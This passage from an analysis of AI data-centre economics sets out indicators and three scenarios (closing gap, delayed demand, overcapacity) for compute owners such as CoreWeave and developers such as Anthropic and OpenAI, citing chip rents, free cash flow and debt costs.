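| Free cash flow | Late | Owner | It recovers while spending still grows | Negative at three of four hyperscalers (company-stated) |
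| Chip lifetimes | Late | Owner | Old chips keep earning | Alphabet assumes six years (company-stated) |
| Write-downs | Late | Owner | They stay small after growth slows | – |

If the gap were closing, developers' revenue would grow faster than their compute spending for several quarters, even as their research compute grew. Anthropic's ratio would move back towards 2, and OpenAI's would pass 1 and keep rising. Chip rents would probably fall gradually as new chips arrived, but would stay above the $2.60 to $4.00 that a new Blackwell site needs. Owners would borrow more cheaply without help from Nvidia or Meta, and their backlogs would depend less on two developers. The owners' free cash flow would improve even as they bought more each year.

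If demand were only delayed, results would still worsen at first. Owners would report low returns and negative free cash flow, some chips would stand idle, and developers' compute ratios would fall as new capacity opened before customers arrived. But paid use would keep growing, owners would find new tenants for returned chips within a few months, and assumed chip lifetimes would not change. Anthropic's 50,000 H200s are a small test. If SpaceX rents them out at about $5 an hour in early 2027, it will have lost some income but will still have found customers. If the chips stay idle or rent only at a much lower price, weak demand becomes more likely.

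Owners could run out of money during a delay. CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, and replacing all of that debt at 16% instead of 9.675% would cost it more than $2 billion a year in extra interest. Credit that expensive could ruin an owner even if its customers were only a year late.

If there were too much capacity, rents for both new and old chips would fall below cost and stay there. Developers would sublet capacity or refuse to renew, tenants would renegotiate their contracts, and owners would cut spending plans because of weak orders. Write-downs would follow, perhaps a year later. Developers could look healthier, because cheaper computing raises the compute ratio even if sales are flat. Anthropic could replace SpaceX's capacity with cheaper capacity, but it would still owe its other cloud suppliers their minimum payments. OpenAI's fixed commitments would also limit its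 gains, and a rival that had signed for less could undercut both.
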